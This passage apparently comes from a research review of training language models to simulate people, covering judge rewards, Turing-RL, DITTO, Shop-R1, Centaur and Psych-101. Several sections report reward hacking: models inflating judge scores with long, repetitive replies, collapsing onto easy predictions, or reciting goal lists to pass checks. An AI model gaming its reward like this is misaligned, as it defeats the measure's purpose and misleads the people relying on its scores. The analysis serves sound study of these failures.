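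The first term is ordinary cloning, except that the model predicts the reply after generating a thought. The second is reinforcement learning on the thoughts, where the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the real reply after that thought. Suppose half of the model's thoughts are that the person will accept the offer to hear about the water cycle, and half are that they will ask something practical. The model gives the real reply a probability of 1% after the first thought and 9% after the second. The average reward is −3.51, so the second thought scores 1.10 above average and the first 1.10 below, and training makes the second more common.

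This bound also discourages thoughts that commit to one kind of reply too early. Suppose people in this position accept the offer half the time and change the subject half the time. A model could pick one of the two at random in its thought and then give that kind of reply a probability of 99%. Its replies would have the right mix, but its average score would be 0.5 ln 0.99 + 0.5 ln 0.01 = −2.31. A model that leaves the choice open in its thought and then gives each kind of reply a probability of 50% scores −0.69.

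### What happened under a similarity judge

For the second signal, Gandhi and colleagues used another copy of the 3-billion-parameter model as a judge to compare each generated reply with the real one. The judge gave up to one point for the same meaning and up to one for including all the same information. The table shows the results on conversations the models had not trained on. Its third column converts the log-probabilities into a typical probability for each token (a word or part of a word). This assumes that the log-probabilities are averages per token, as the paper's use of perplexity implies.

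| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Typical probability per token | Chosen over the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 2.8% | 36.5% |
| Supervised | −1.72 | 17.9% | 47.25% |
| Hidden-variable thoughts | −1.24 | 28.9% | 49.75% |
| Judge reward, no thoughts | −4.4 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Judge reward, with thoughts | −10.2 | 0.004% | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without thoughts and 1.8 with them, while the models became worse at predicting people than they had been at the start. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The models wrote very long replies, repeated details of the conversation, asked needless questions and put several alternative replies in brackets. Filters stopped some of these tricks, and an added reward based on length led to new ones.

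Longer replies scored higher because a reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to include whatever the person said, and neither of the two criteria directly penalises the rest. Gandhi and colleagues had also considered scoring intention and style. But on 50 examples rated by people, even the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores that correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.35 on those criteria, compared with over 0.5 on the two they kept. The final reward therefore measured the content of a reply but not its style.

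The fall to −10.2 may overstate how bad the thinking model became. When the model drafts one reply in its thoughts, every other reply becomes improbable, including the real one, even if the model would draft something different next time. But this doesn't explain its complete failure with the human annotators.

That human test was small. Two annotators compared 100 replies per model with the real ones and chose the more natural and appropriate reply in each pair. The gap between supervised training and the hidden-variable method was five judgements out of 200, so only the log-probabilities show that the thoughts helped. The test also measured whether replies suited the conversation, not whether annotators could tell who wrote them.

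### Rewarding replies that pass for the person's

Wang and colleagues object that both of these signals depend on the one reply the person happened to give. Their method, Turing-RL, rewards an 8-billion-parameter model for replies that a judge can't distinguish from the person's. They first train the model with supervised learning on real replies, each paired with reasoning that could have led to it. The model then gets a few of a person's past conversations, a short summary of their habits and the current conversation, and writes four candidate replies.

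The judge, a model with 397 billion parameters, compares each candidate with the real reply without knowing which is which. It scores both on whether they respond to the right thing, have a plausible aim and match the person's style, and subtracts points for faults such as sounding like an assistant. The difference becomes a rating s from 1, where the real reply is clearly the person's, to 7, where the model's reply looks clearly more authentic. A 4 means that the judge can't tell. The reward is

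r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

In the rain example, the real reply got 2.8 points and the model's reply, "What is the water cycle?", got 2.0, which made the rating 3 and the reward 0.33. Most of the difference came from style. The judge said that this person consistently types in lower case and often leaves out question marks, but five of the person's seven earlier messages begin with a capital letter and six end with a question mark. With full marks for style, the model's reply would have had 2.7 points, a rating of 4 and a reward of 0.5. The judge identified the right author, but the reward it gave the model was partly based on a mistake about the person's style.

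A separate penalty applies to length. On chat data, a reply between 0.6 and 1.4 times as long as the real one incurs no penalty, while a reply twice as long loses 0.09. The training signal therefore depends partly on matching the real reply's length, though not its content.

The human test with 360 participants also covered two other models. Sixty participants judged each model on each kind of conversation. The percentages show how often participants mistook the model's reply for the person's, with a margin of error of about five or six points.

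| Training | Chat with an assistant | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

On chat, Turing-RL did significantly better than both alternatives. On Reddit, it beat supervised training but showed no significant difference from the similarity reward. Reddit was also harder for participants, who had more to read and took about 40% longer over each choice.

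The cap at 5 exists because early versions learned to seem more human than the humans. Some of that incentive remains, since a rating of 5 still gives a reward of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a rating of 4. The results suggest that this matters, as participants picked the chat model more than half the time, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated its replies about 4.3 on average. As with the commuter who usually takes route A, a judge may prefer a reply that exaggerates what is typical of the person. Capping the rating at 4 would remove the extra reward.

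A model can also pass for someone without accurately predicting what they will say. On a scale from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real reply, Turing-RL's replies scored about 5 on chat and 3 on Reddit. A model trained for similarity scored about the same, and both models nearly always said something different from the real person. In conversations about booking services, where the range of likely replies is narrower, similarity reached 32.

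### Why the two studies can both be right

Gandhi and colleagues found that rewards from a judge ruined a model of human conversation, while Wang and colleagues found that such rewards produced the best one. But the two judges had different tasks. The first checked whether a reply contained what the person had said, so a long, polite paragraph could pass. The second had to pick which of two replies the person wrote, and could easily rule out such a paragraph.

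The second study's similarity reward is the closer match to the first study's judge, and the findings partly agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings showed that this reward did not make replies significantly harder to distinguish from the person's than supervised training had, but it didn't lead to a collapse either. That version of the reward deducted points for unsupported additions and gave zero to replies that sounded like an assistant's. The judge applying it was also over a hundred times as large as the first study's. Gandhi and colleagues had found that their models' tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, which they couldn't afford to use for training.

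The second study's comparison with log-probability training is less fair than it seems. Its version dropped the first term of the gradient, which trains the reply itself, because training was more stable without it. The rest of the gradient teaches the model which thoughts to have, but does not systematically train it to produce the person's words after each thought. Although the model had already been through supervised training, this was still not the method that had done best in the first study. The model scored poorly with the automatic judge, so Wang and colleagues left it out of the human test.

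Each study also relied on an automatic measure that resembles the training signal it recommends. Gandhi and colleagues measured log-probability, while Wang and colleagues used a judge with much the same instructions as the one in training. Wang and colleagues don't report how much probability the model trained with Turing-RL gives to real replies, so it could have become more convincing while giving very little probability to much of what people say. Researchers could settle the matter by training the same model separately with each complete method, then measuring both the probability it gives to real replies and how often people mistake its replies for a person's.

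### Judges that models learn to fool

Unlike the discriminator in GAIL, the judge in Turing-RL stays the same throughout training. If it scores one reply slightly above all others, the reward is highest for a model that always gives that reply, and only a weak KL penalty discourages this. A judge that sees one reply at a time can't detect the lack of variety.

A judge can also learn the wrong signs that a person wrote a message. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot companion whose reward came partly from a classifier trained to separate human messages from machine-written ones. When the classifier was trained on messages without their context, it learned surface features of style, and the chatbot learned to write human-sounding replies that didn't make sense in the conversation. Such a classifier would rate "haha same" as human after any message, even an explanation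 of rain. To fix this, the team added training conversations in which a machine-written reply replaced the real one, and others in which the last message before the reply was replaced with one from a different conversation.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) also trains a classifier instead of prompting a general-purpose model, citing earlier evidence that prompted judges are bad at telling human text from AI text. Wang and colleagues' results are more favourable to prompted judges, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually identified the real reply at least as accurately as the human participants did. But the tasks differ, because that judge had the person's history and a real reply to compare.

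The classifier in this study reads all the simulated user's messages in a conversation, and the reward is 1 if the classifier puts the probability that they are real above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A conversation that scores 0.51 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.99, which removes the incentive to seem more human than people do. Other parts of the reward check whether the simulated user raises everything on its list of goals and ends the conversation at the right time. The check on goals is easy to exploit, for example by reciting the whole list in the first message, which few real customers would do.

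### Learning from written criticism

A score of 0.33 doesn't show whether a model's question about the water cycle was too formal or too predictable. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called DITTO on explanations as well as scores. The model writes a draft, and a judge scores it and describes what to improve. Given the criticism, the same model then writes a second version, which also gets a score.

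Suppose two drafts score 0.2 and 0.4, and their revisions score 0.6 and 0.8. The program puts all four in one GRPO group, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The drafts get advantages of −1.34 and −0.45, and the revisions +0.45 and +1.34. Training then makes the revisions more probable as answers to the original prompt, which doesn't include the criticism, so the model learns to write straight away what it would have written after being corrected. A second update compares the revisions only with each other, this time with the criticism included, so the model also gets better at using criticism.

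Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of ten tasks called SOUL, using about a thousand examples from each. They reported that its average score rose from 0.533 to 0.726, a 36% improvement. Ordinary GRPO, trained on the same data with only the scores as feedback, reached 0.678, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't need the written criticism.

SOUL presents all ten tasks as tests of human-like behaviour, but they measure quite different things.

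| What a high score requires | Task | Before training | Scores only | With criticism | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling people | MirrorBench | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.536 |
| | UserLLM | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.930 | 0.575 |
| | TwinVoice | 0.430 | 0.470 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| | Mistakes | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.570 |
| Resembling characters in novels | LifeChoices | 0.670 | 0.690 | 0.800 | 0.870 |
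| | CoSER | 0.435 | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.659 |
| Reasoning correctly about beliefs | FanToM | 0.780 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| | HiToM | 0.580 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.700 |
| | ToMi | 0.680 | 0.820 | 0.930 | 0.880 |
| Succeeding socially | Sotopia | 0.277 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.300 |

DITTO beat GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model, on six tasks, but four of those six are in the last two groups. FanToM, HiToM and ToMi ask who knows or believes what in a story, and each question has a right answer. People sometimes answer wrongly, so beyond some point a model that scores higher resembles them less.

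Sotopia rewards the model for achieving its goals in a conversation while keeping its secrets and staying on good terms. In one training example, the model plays a seller who needs at least $17.30 from a buyer with less to spend. The model receives criticism for being dismissive, along with advice to find a form of deal that the buyer could accept. This is good advice for a seller, but many real sellers would be dismissive and lose the sale, so a model meant to reproduce their behaviour should sometimes do the same.

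The first group is the one relevant to likeness, and its results are good but uneven. In MirrorBench, the model writes the user's side of real conversations, which is then compared with what the user wrote. In TwinVoice, the model chooses which of four replies matches a given person's way of writing, and criticism clearly helped. In Mistakes, the model reads a maths problem and a description of a pupil's misconception, then predicts which wrong answer the pupil would choose. Criticism made no clear difference there, since Sun and colleagues tested only 100 examples per task, which makes a gap of 0.02 just two examples.

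Even in this group, the highest-scoring behaviour isn't always the most human. In one part of UserLLM, an assistant dodges the user's question and suggests another topic. The simulated user gets full marks for insisting on its question every time, though real people sometimes give up. A better test would measure how often people insist and reward the model for matching that rate.

The judge during training was usually GPT-5 nano, a small model. DITTO outscored it on nine of the ten tasks, so DITTO wasn't just learning to copy the judge. It can still pick up the judge's blind spots, and Sun and colleagues found no published check of the judge against human ratings for the part of UserLLM about insisting.

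### Rewards for shopping

Actions on a website seem easier to score than conversation, because the record shows exactly what the customer did next. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 52,137 recorded sessions from a large online shop. At each step the model reads the pages visited so far, writes a reason and predicts whether the customer will search, click or end the session. It also has to name the button clicked or the words searched for.

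A reward only for exactly correct predictions would almost always be zero, since a page can have thousands of things to click. The model therefore gets 0.5 for a valid format, 0.3 for the right type of action, and 0.2 for including the details that a click or search needs. If its button name or search words are close enough to the real ones, it also gets about 1,000 times the similarity between them. The factor is so large to stop the model from ending every session, since that is the only action that needs no details.

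A 3-billion-parameter model predicted 16.76% of actions exactly after supervised training and 27.72% after training with these rewards. This is a relative improvement of 65%, though the results are less encouraging when broken down by action.

| Exactly correct | Clicks | Searches | Ends of sessions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 4.93% | 3.84% | 49.80% | 16.76% |
| With Shop-R1's rewards | 7.39% | 7.53% | 81.84% | 27.72% |

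These figures imply that customers end the session at about 27% of the test steps. A program that always predicted the end would score about 27% too. About four fifths of the improvement came from predicting ends more often. When the customer clicked something, the trained model predicted a click of any kind only 10% of the time, compared with 39% before training. A version with 0.5 billion parameters had the same overall score of 27.72%, and it correctly predicted 97% of the ends but got almost everything else wrong.

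The factor of 1,000 may not have prevented this because of the way GRPO scales rewards. If one prediction in a group of four correctly ends a session and earns 0.8, while the other three earn 0.5, dividing by the standard deviation gives the first an advantage of 1.73. If the customer clicked instead, and one prediction names the right button and earns 1,001 while the others earn 1, its advantage is also 1.73. The factor makes a difference only when the predictions in a group earn more than two different rewards.

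The factor did help with variety. Without it, exact accuracy was practically unchanged at 27.83%, but the F1 score, which gives each type of action equal weight, fell from 31% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues say they want to learn the tendencies in real users' behaviour, and exact accuracy alone would not have shown that those tendencies had been lost. The test also covers only the next action. In a rollout, a simulated shopper that ends sessions too readily would leave before looking at much, so a shop using it to test a new page would learn little about the page.

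A separate reward for the model's written reasons measured how confident the model was in each word, because nobody knew the customers' real reasons. This encourages the model to be confident whether or not the reason it gives is the customer's. Removing this reward changed exact accuracy by less than a point.

### Consistency and fidelity

Over a longer conversation, a simulated person can also contradict itself. A model that plays a depressed patient may become cheerful after one kind remark from the therapist. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid this. They gave a model a written description of a patient, a student or a conversation partner, and had a judge model check its lines in three ways:

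- *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that fit the description.
- *Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that contradict no earlier line. If one line in ten contradicts an earlier one, the score is 8/9.
- *Question-and-answer consistency* is the share of questions about the character that have the same answer whether the judge works from the description or from the conversation so far.

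They used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward, scoring every line of the conversation and training with proximal policy optimisation. This clearly made the model stick to its description. Compared with the untrained model, consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and it stayed high in long conversations. The judge agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, more often than the raters agreed with one another.

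Sticking to a description makes a model resemble a person only if the description is accurate and the person is that consistent. A simulated patient who answers every question with "I feel hopeless" could score perfectly on all three measures. Real patients feel better at times, change their minds and contradict themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes of this kind, and warn against treating consistent characters as faithful representations of real groups of people. Their experiments couldn't test fidelity, because a language model wrote the patients' descriptions and there were no real patients to compare with.

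If a model of a commuter is rewarded for matching the description "usually takes route A", it can take A every day without contradicting the description, but it will be wrong whenever she takes B. If she says she always takes A, the reward trains the model to repeat her mistake.

A model should be as inconsistent as real people are. Researchers could apply the same three measures to recorded conversations with patients, and reward a model for coming close to those scores instead of for reaching 1. The model could still contradict itself as often as patients do but about different things, so researchers would also need to test it against what particular patients said.

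## Language models fitted to human choices in experiments

Participants in a psychology experiment usually have to press one of a few keys, so it is easy to measure how much probability a model assigned to the key they pressed. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used such data to build Centaur, a language model meant to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words.

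The Psych-101 dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on subjects such as gambling, memory and learning to sort objects into categories. It records each participant's whole session as text. In a sorting task, for example, the transcript gives the instructions and then describes every trial, such as one in which the participant sees a small white triangle, presses R and learns that R was correct.

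Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta. Further training lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the participants' choices. The loss excludes the rest of the text, which has about 24 tokens for every choice. This is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the whole transcript so far, including the participant's own earlier choices.

The training leaves Llama's parameters unchanged and learns small additions to them, known as *low-rank adapters*. If a layer of the network multiplies its input X by a table of weights W, the adapted layer computes

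Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where α sets the adapter's influence. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has 67 million entries. L₁ has 8,192 rows and r columns, and L₂ has r rows and 8,192 columns, where r is the adapter's *rank*. At Centaur's rank of 8, the two tables have only 131,072 entries between them. Over the whole model, the additions come to 0.15% of the original parameters.

### New participants and new tasks

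Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with Llama and with 14 models designed for particular kinds of task, such as the reinforcement learning models that psychologists fit to bandit tasks. They also tested on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average NLL, which is comparable only within a row because the number of options varies between rows.

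| What is new | Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | Psych-101 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story | Treasure hunt with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure | Choice between three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject | Logic questions from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

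For new participants, these scores mean that Centaur gave a typical response a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment. But the comparison favours Centaur somewhat, because each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to work out whether she was a fast or slow learner. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit the specialised models to each person separately.

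The new tasks also differ in how far they are from the training data. Psych-101 includes the treasure hunt with spaceships, as well as choices between two options and between more than three. The specialised model for the three-option task used parameters from a two-option experiment, and its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 from guessing. The logic questions are a harder test, because Binz and colleagues deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data.

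### When the model continues from its own choices

In all these tests, Centaur only had to predict a real participant's next choice. Namazova and colleagues give an example of a model that does this well but fails in a rollout, where it continues from its own choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out more often for the first 50 trials and another does so for the next 50, and a participant notices after a few trials and switches once. A model that repeats the previous choice with a probability of 99% predicts her choices extremely well, with an average NLL of 0.06. But if it starts at random and runs on its own, it is as likely to end up on the worse machine as on the better one.

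Binz and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back into it in three experiments. In the horizon task, participants choose between two slot machines after four practice trials, knowing whether they have one free choice or six. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. In the treasure hunt, its simulated participants varied in how far they planned ahead, much as real ones do. In the third experiment, participants had to predict other players' moves in economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% about an artificial player, and human participants had also predicted the artificial player less accurately. In the original paper, the 64% figure applies only to this experiment, though Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments.

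Namazova and colleagues also tried the horizon task and reached a less favourable conclusion. People are more willing to try the machine that looks worse when they have six choices left, because they can use what they learn. They then choose the better machine more and more often. Centaur didn't explore more when it had more trials left, and its choices didn't improve comparably over the trials. This partly conflicts with Binz and colleagues, who had reported a human-like amount of exploration. However, the two studies measured different things, and a simulated player can earn as much as people do while making different choices.

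In a task where the better slot machine changed halfway, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Llama predicted the choices less well but adapted more. The comparison data came from a simulated learner, so the result is only indirect evidence of how closely the models resemble people. Centaur failed most clearly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Participants have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one, and a specialised model predicted and simulated people's choices better.

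### Past choices as a shortcut

A model can predict many choices without any information about the experiment, for example by always predicting that the participant will repeat the previous choice. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suspect that much of Centaur's success comes from such patterns in people's choices. They tested it with only the participant's past choices. In a separate critique, Liu and Ding removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with misleading ones. Each pair used four experiments and reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without information that a participant would need.

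Live Science calls this problem overfitting, but Centaur's results on new participants don't fit the usual meaning of that term, which is that a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. A shortcut can also work well on new people if they show the same patterns. The test with misleading instructions can be interpreted differently too. If the earlier choices in the transcript show that the participant wasn't following those instructions, a good forecaster should give the choices more weight.

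Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur, then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments and measured how well eight of the models still predicted people. Their measure is

R = (ln k − NLL with text removed) / (ln k − NLL with the full text),

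where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.44 with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions, it retains 0.21/0.25 = 84% of its advantage over guessing.

| What the model receives | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Transcript without instructions | 0.84 |
| The same, with details of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
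| Past choices alone | −0.26 |

Masking replaces details with general phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" but keeps the layout of each trial. It accounts for 75.7% of the total loss and eliminates the models' remaining advantage over guessing. The models therefore depend heavily on what participants saw and what feedback they received. Oh and Gobet confirm Liu and Ding's finding that removing the instructions reduces performance only slightly. They also find that past choices alone work well in the two sequential experiments that Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average.

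The negative numbers mean that the models did worse than guessing, probably because they had never seen masked transcripts in training. A model trained on past choices alone might do much better, so the experiment shows what information these models use, but not how much information past choices contain. Oh and Gobet tested their own models rather than the original Centaur.

In another experiment, researchers shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the trained models' predictions for a task in which participants pick the odd one out of three objects, where each trial is independent of the last. It did change their predictions for a task in which participants choose between money now and money later, where each offer depends on the previous answer. A model that treated every transcript as the same kind of sequence would not show this difference.

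A model can use the right information without using it as people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of how the treasure hunt works, without training them on human choices. These models' fit to people's behaviour was close to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, O'Grady (2025) reports that critics found Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. Binz and colleagues had instead predicted reaction times from how evenly Centaur spread its probability over the options. This worked better than the same calculation with Llama, so Centaur's uncertainty can indicate which choices take people longer, even if the model can't produce realistic times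 itself.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments, continuing a story about a participant, but accepts that it may still predict people well. This is an objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. A model of human behaviour only needs to behave as people do, including in experiments it hasn't encountered.

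### How large the model has to be

Oh and Gobet's fourteen models come from four families and have between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On Psych-101, training improved scores about ten times as much as increasing model size did. Training lowered the NLL of the smallest Qwen model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, from 0.731 to 0.528, and using a 14-billion-parameter model lowered it by another 0.019. These scores are averages over 38 tasks, so they are not comparable with Centaur's 0.44, which is an average over responses.

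A larger adapter can make up for a smaller model. Oh and Gobet trained their own copy of Centaur, with 70 billion parameters and an adapter of rank 8, and looked for the smallest model that could match it:

| Adapter rank of the smaller model | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion |
| 8 | 3 billion |
| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or 64 | 0.6 billion |

A Llama model with 1 billion parameters also matched the copy when fitted with a rank-64 adapter. Researchers therefore don't need a very large model to reach Centaur's accuracy on these experiments. But the copy might also have improved with a larger adapter, so the table doesn't show that a model with 0.6 billion parameters is as good as one with 70 billion under equal conditions.

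The results differ for 18 experiments outside the training data. The ranges and gains in this table are for the eight Qwen and Llama models, all with rank-16 adapters.

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of the trained models | 0.509–0.537 | 0.788–1.033 |
| Gain from ten times as many parameters, Qwen | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Gain from ten times as many parameters, Llama | 0.026 | 0.172 |
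| NLL of the best untuned model | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Trained models that beat it, out of 14 | 14 | 3 |

The best untuned model, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, is larger than most of the trained ones. The last row therefore shows that training a small model on familiar experiments often doesn't make up for its size when the experiment is new. It doesn't show that training on human choices usually makes a model worse.

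More participants in the same experiments would not help much. As Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of participants, the largest model's gain from each doubling fell from 0.016 to 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008. Every subset they used covered all 160 experiments, so they couldn't measure the benefit of adding more kinds of experiment, which they suspect is larger. They propose using their models to estimate the noise ceiling, but only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

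### What post-training does to likeness

The new experiments came from Psych-201, a larger collection with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* to study which language models behave most like people before they are trained on human choices. *Post-training* turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant. Companies often publish both versions, so researchers can compare a *base model* with the assistant made from it.

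Binz and colleagues did this for models of various sizes from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. For each experiment, they divided the difference between the two versions' average NLL by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives an effect size called Cohen's *d*. They then averaged *d* over the experiments. A positive number means the base model predicted people better.

| Purpose of the post-training | Average *d* |
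|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning step by step | 0.14 |
| Handling images | 0.07 |

By the usual convention, even 0.2 counts as a small effect, but the base model predicted better in almost every comparison, whatever the family, size or purpose. The result also held when the researchers presented the transcripts in each assistant's usual conversation format, which made the assistants' predictions even worse.

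Newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but post-training worsened their predictions more. In the Qwen family, the average *d* for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Overconfidence could explain only part of the assistants' worse NLL, because their best guesses also matched people's choices less often, and overconfidence alone wouldn't change those guesses. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human habits and mistakes from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. That would fit the pattern, but they didn't test it by changing one part of post-training at a time.

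Post-training doesn't have to reduce a model's likeness to humans. Centaur was post-trained on human choices, and this improved predictions by an average *d* of 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data. The size of that benefit is uncertain, but post-training had the opposite effect on the assistants. Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and questionnaire results, made almost no difference by comparison, changing the predictions by a *d* of between −0.02 and 0.02.

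### Training a model to give reasons

Centaur predicts a choice without giving a reason. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write out its reasoning before predicting a choice. They used 14,564 problems in which people choose between two gambles. In one problem, option A pays $27 for certain, while option B pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%. Option B is worth $31.70 on average, and about 71% of participants chose it.

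The model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, writes twelve answers to each problem. Each answer contains some reasoning and ends with a prediction of the share of people who choose each option. The reward is

R = 1 − |predicted share for B − actual share for B|,

with up to 0.5 extra for putting the answer in the right format. A prediction of 60% for the problem above earns 0.89. Zhu and colleagues then train the model with Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

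Rewarding a policy for naming the commuter's route taught it to choose A every day. This reward avoids that collapse because it is highest when the model outputs the true percentage. The method therefore needs problems that many people have faced, and the model learns the behaviour of a group.

Reinforcement learning reduced the mean squared error on 1,462 new problems from 0.0694 to 0.0148, a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Supervised training without reasoning reached 0.0144, and Centaur's method reached 0.0155. These differences are not statistically significant, so reinforcement learning provided reasons without improving accuracy, and it needed much more computing. A specialised neural network from 2021 had done better than all three methods, with an error of 0.0113.

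Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model used its written reasons to reach its prediction. They removed the final prediction from each answer and had the other version of the model finish it.

| Source of the reasoning | Untrained model predicts | Trained model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.0694 | 0.0695 |
| Trained model | 0.0212 | 0.0148 |

The trained model lost its entire advantage when it was given the untrained model's reasoning, and the untrained model achieved 88% of the improvement from training when it was given the trained model's reasoning. Reasoning from the models with supervised training didn't help the untrained model at all. The text therefore clearly affects the prediction. However, the researchers removed only the formal prediction at the end of the reasoning, and the rest often works towards an estimate. Some of the benefit may therefore come from copying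 a number or a strong hint rather than from the psychological considerations that precede it.

The reasons the model generates also don't reliably show what drives the choices. After training, the most common reasons were the average value of the gambles and people's dislike of risk. Zhu and colleagues then replaced the human data with artificial choices that always went to the gamble with the higher average value. The reasoning shifted towards calculating averages, as it should, but still sometimes included dislike of risk, which did not affect those choices. In another artificial dataset, the choices depended only on the gambles' complexity, meaning their number of possible outcomes. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1, yet complexity rose only from about sixteenth to sixth place among the reasons it generated. The model may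 have kept generating its usual explanations because the instructions still described the task as predicting people's choices.

The method also depends on a capable starting model. With Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model that failed to calculate average values in its reasoning, reinforcement learning reached an error of 0.0526, compared with 0.0162 for supervised training. Zhu and colleagues doubt that the method could discover a new psychological theory, since it seems to bring out ideas that the model already has.

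### New images and new rules

The work on gambles tests models on new problems of a familiar kind. *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) examined a larger change, using a task in which people named the object in a distorted picture. Hou trained four models on either the answers people gave or the correct answers, then tested them on a kind of distortion missing from the training data, such as blurring. Training on human answers gave a better negative log-likelihood in all 36 comparisons, and the advantage was statistically clear in at least 31.

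In a separate experiment with other pictures and participants, the result reversed. Training on correct answers gave the better NLL in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven showed no clear difference. The comparisons reuse the same models and pictures, so they are far from independent, but the overall pattern is strong. When a person misidentified a picture, however, models trained on human answers picked the same wrong object 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than models trained on correct answers. Some of what they learned about particular human mistakes therefore carried over to the new experiment, even though their probabilities as a whole did not.

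Hou's results also qualify the finding about post-training. Two of the four models were versions their developers had trained further to make decisions. After Hou adjusted all the models' confidence, these two predicted people in the separate experiment better than their predecessors did. Training on human answers then reduced or reversed that lead in 16 of 18 comparisons, so the model most like people at the start is not necessarily the best one to train.

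Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, studied how to simulate people's choices when the rules of a game change. They used three kinds of economic game, in which people contribute to a shared fund, bargain in groups of three or try to anticipate another player's request for money. One language model read the records of earlier participants and scored their behavioural traits from 0 to 10. Another, which wasn't trained on human choices, played the game with those scores in its prompt. The researchers selected the traits that helped the simulation most under one set of rules, then tested them with new participants under different rules.

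A profile with just the best trait brought the simulated results closer to the human ones than a general-purpose persona or no profile did, and adding more traits gave no clear benefit. The traits that helped most under the old rules generally also helped most under the new ones. Profiles from one kind of game were much less dependable in another. Some made predictions less accurate than using no profile, and in all three games the best profile came from records of that game.

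## Data for the average person and for one particular person

A model can reproduce how people typically play an economic game and still be wrong about any one player. To predict that player's choices, it needs data on how they differ from everyone else's. A long record of the player's choices would show this directly, but few people have left one, so researchers have also tried interviews, blog posts, published averages and betting prices.

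### What each kind of data leaves out

| Data | What it can teach about a commuter | What it leaves out |
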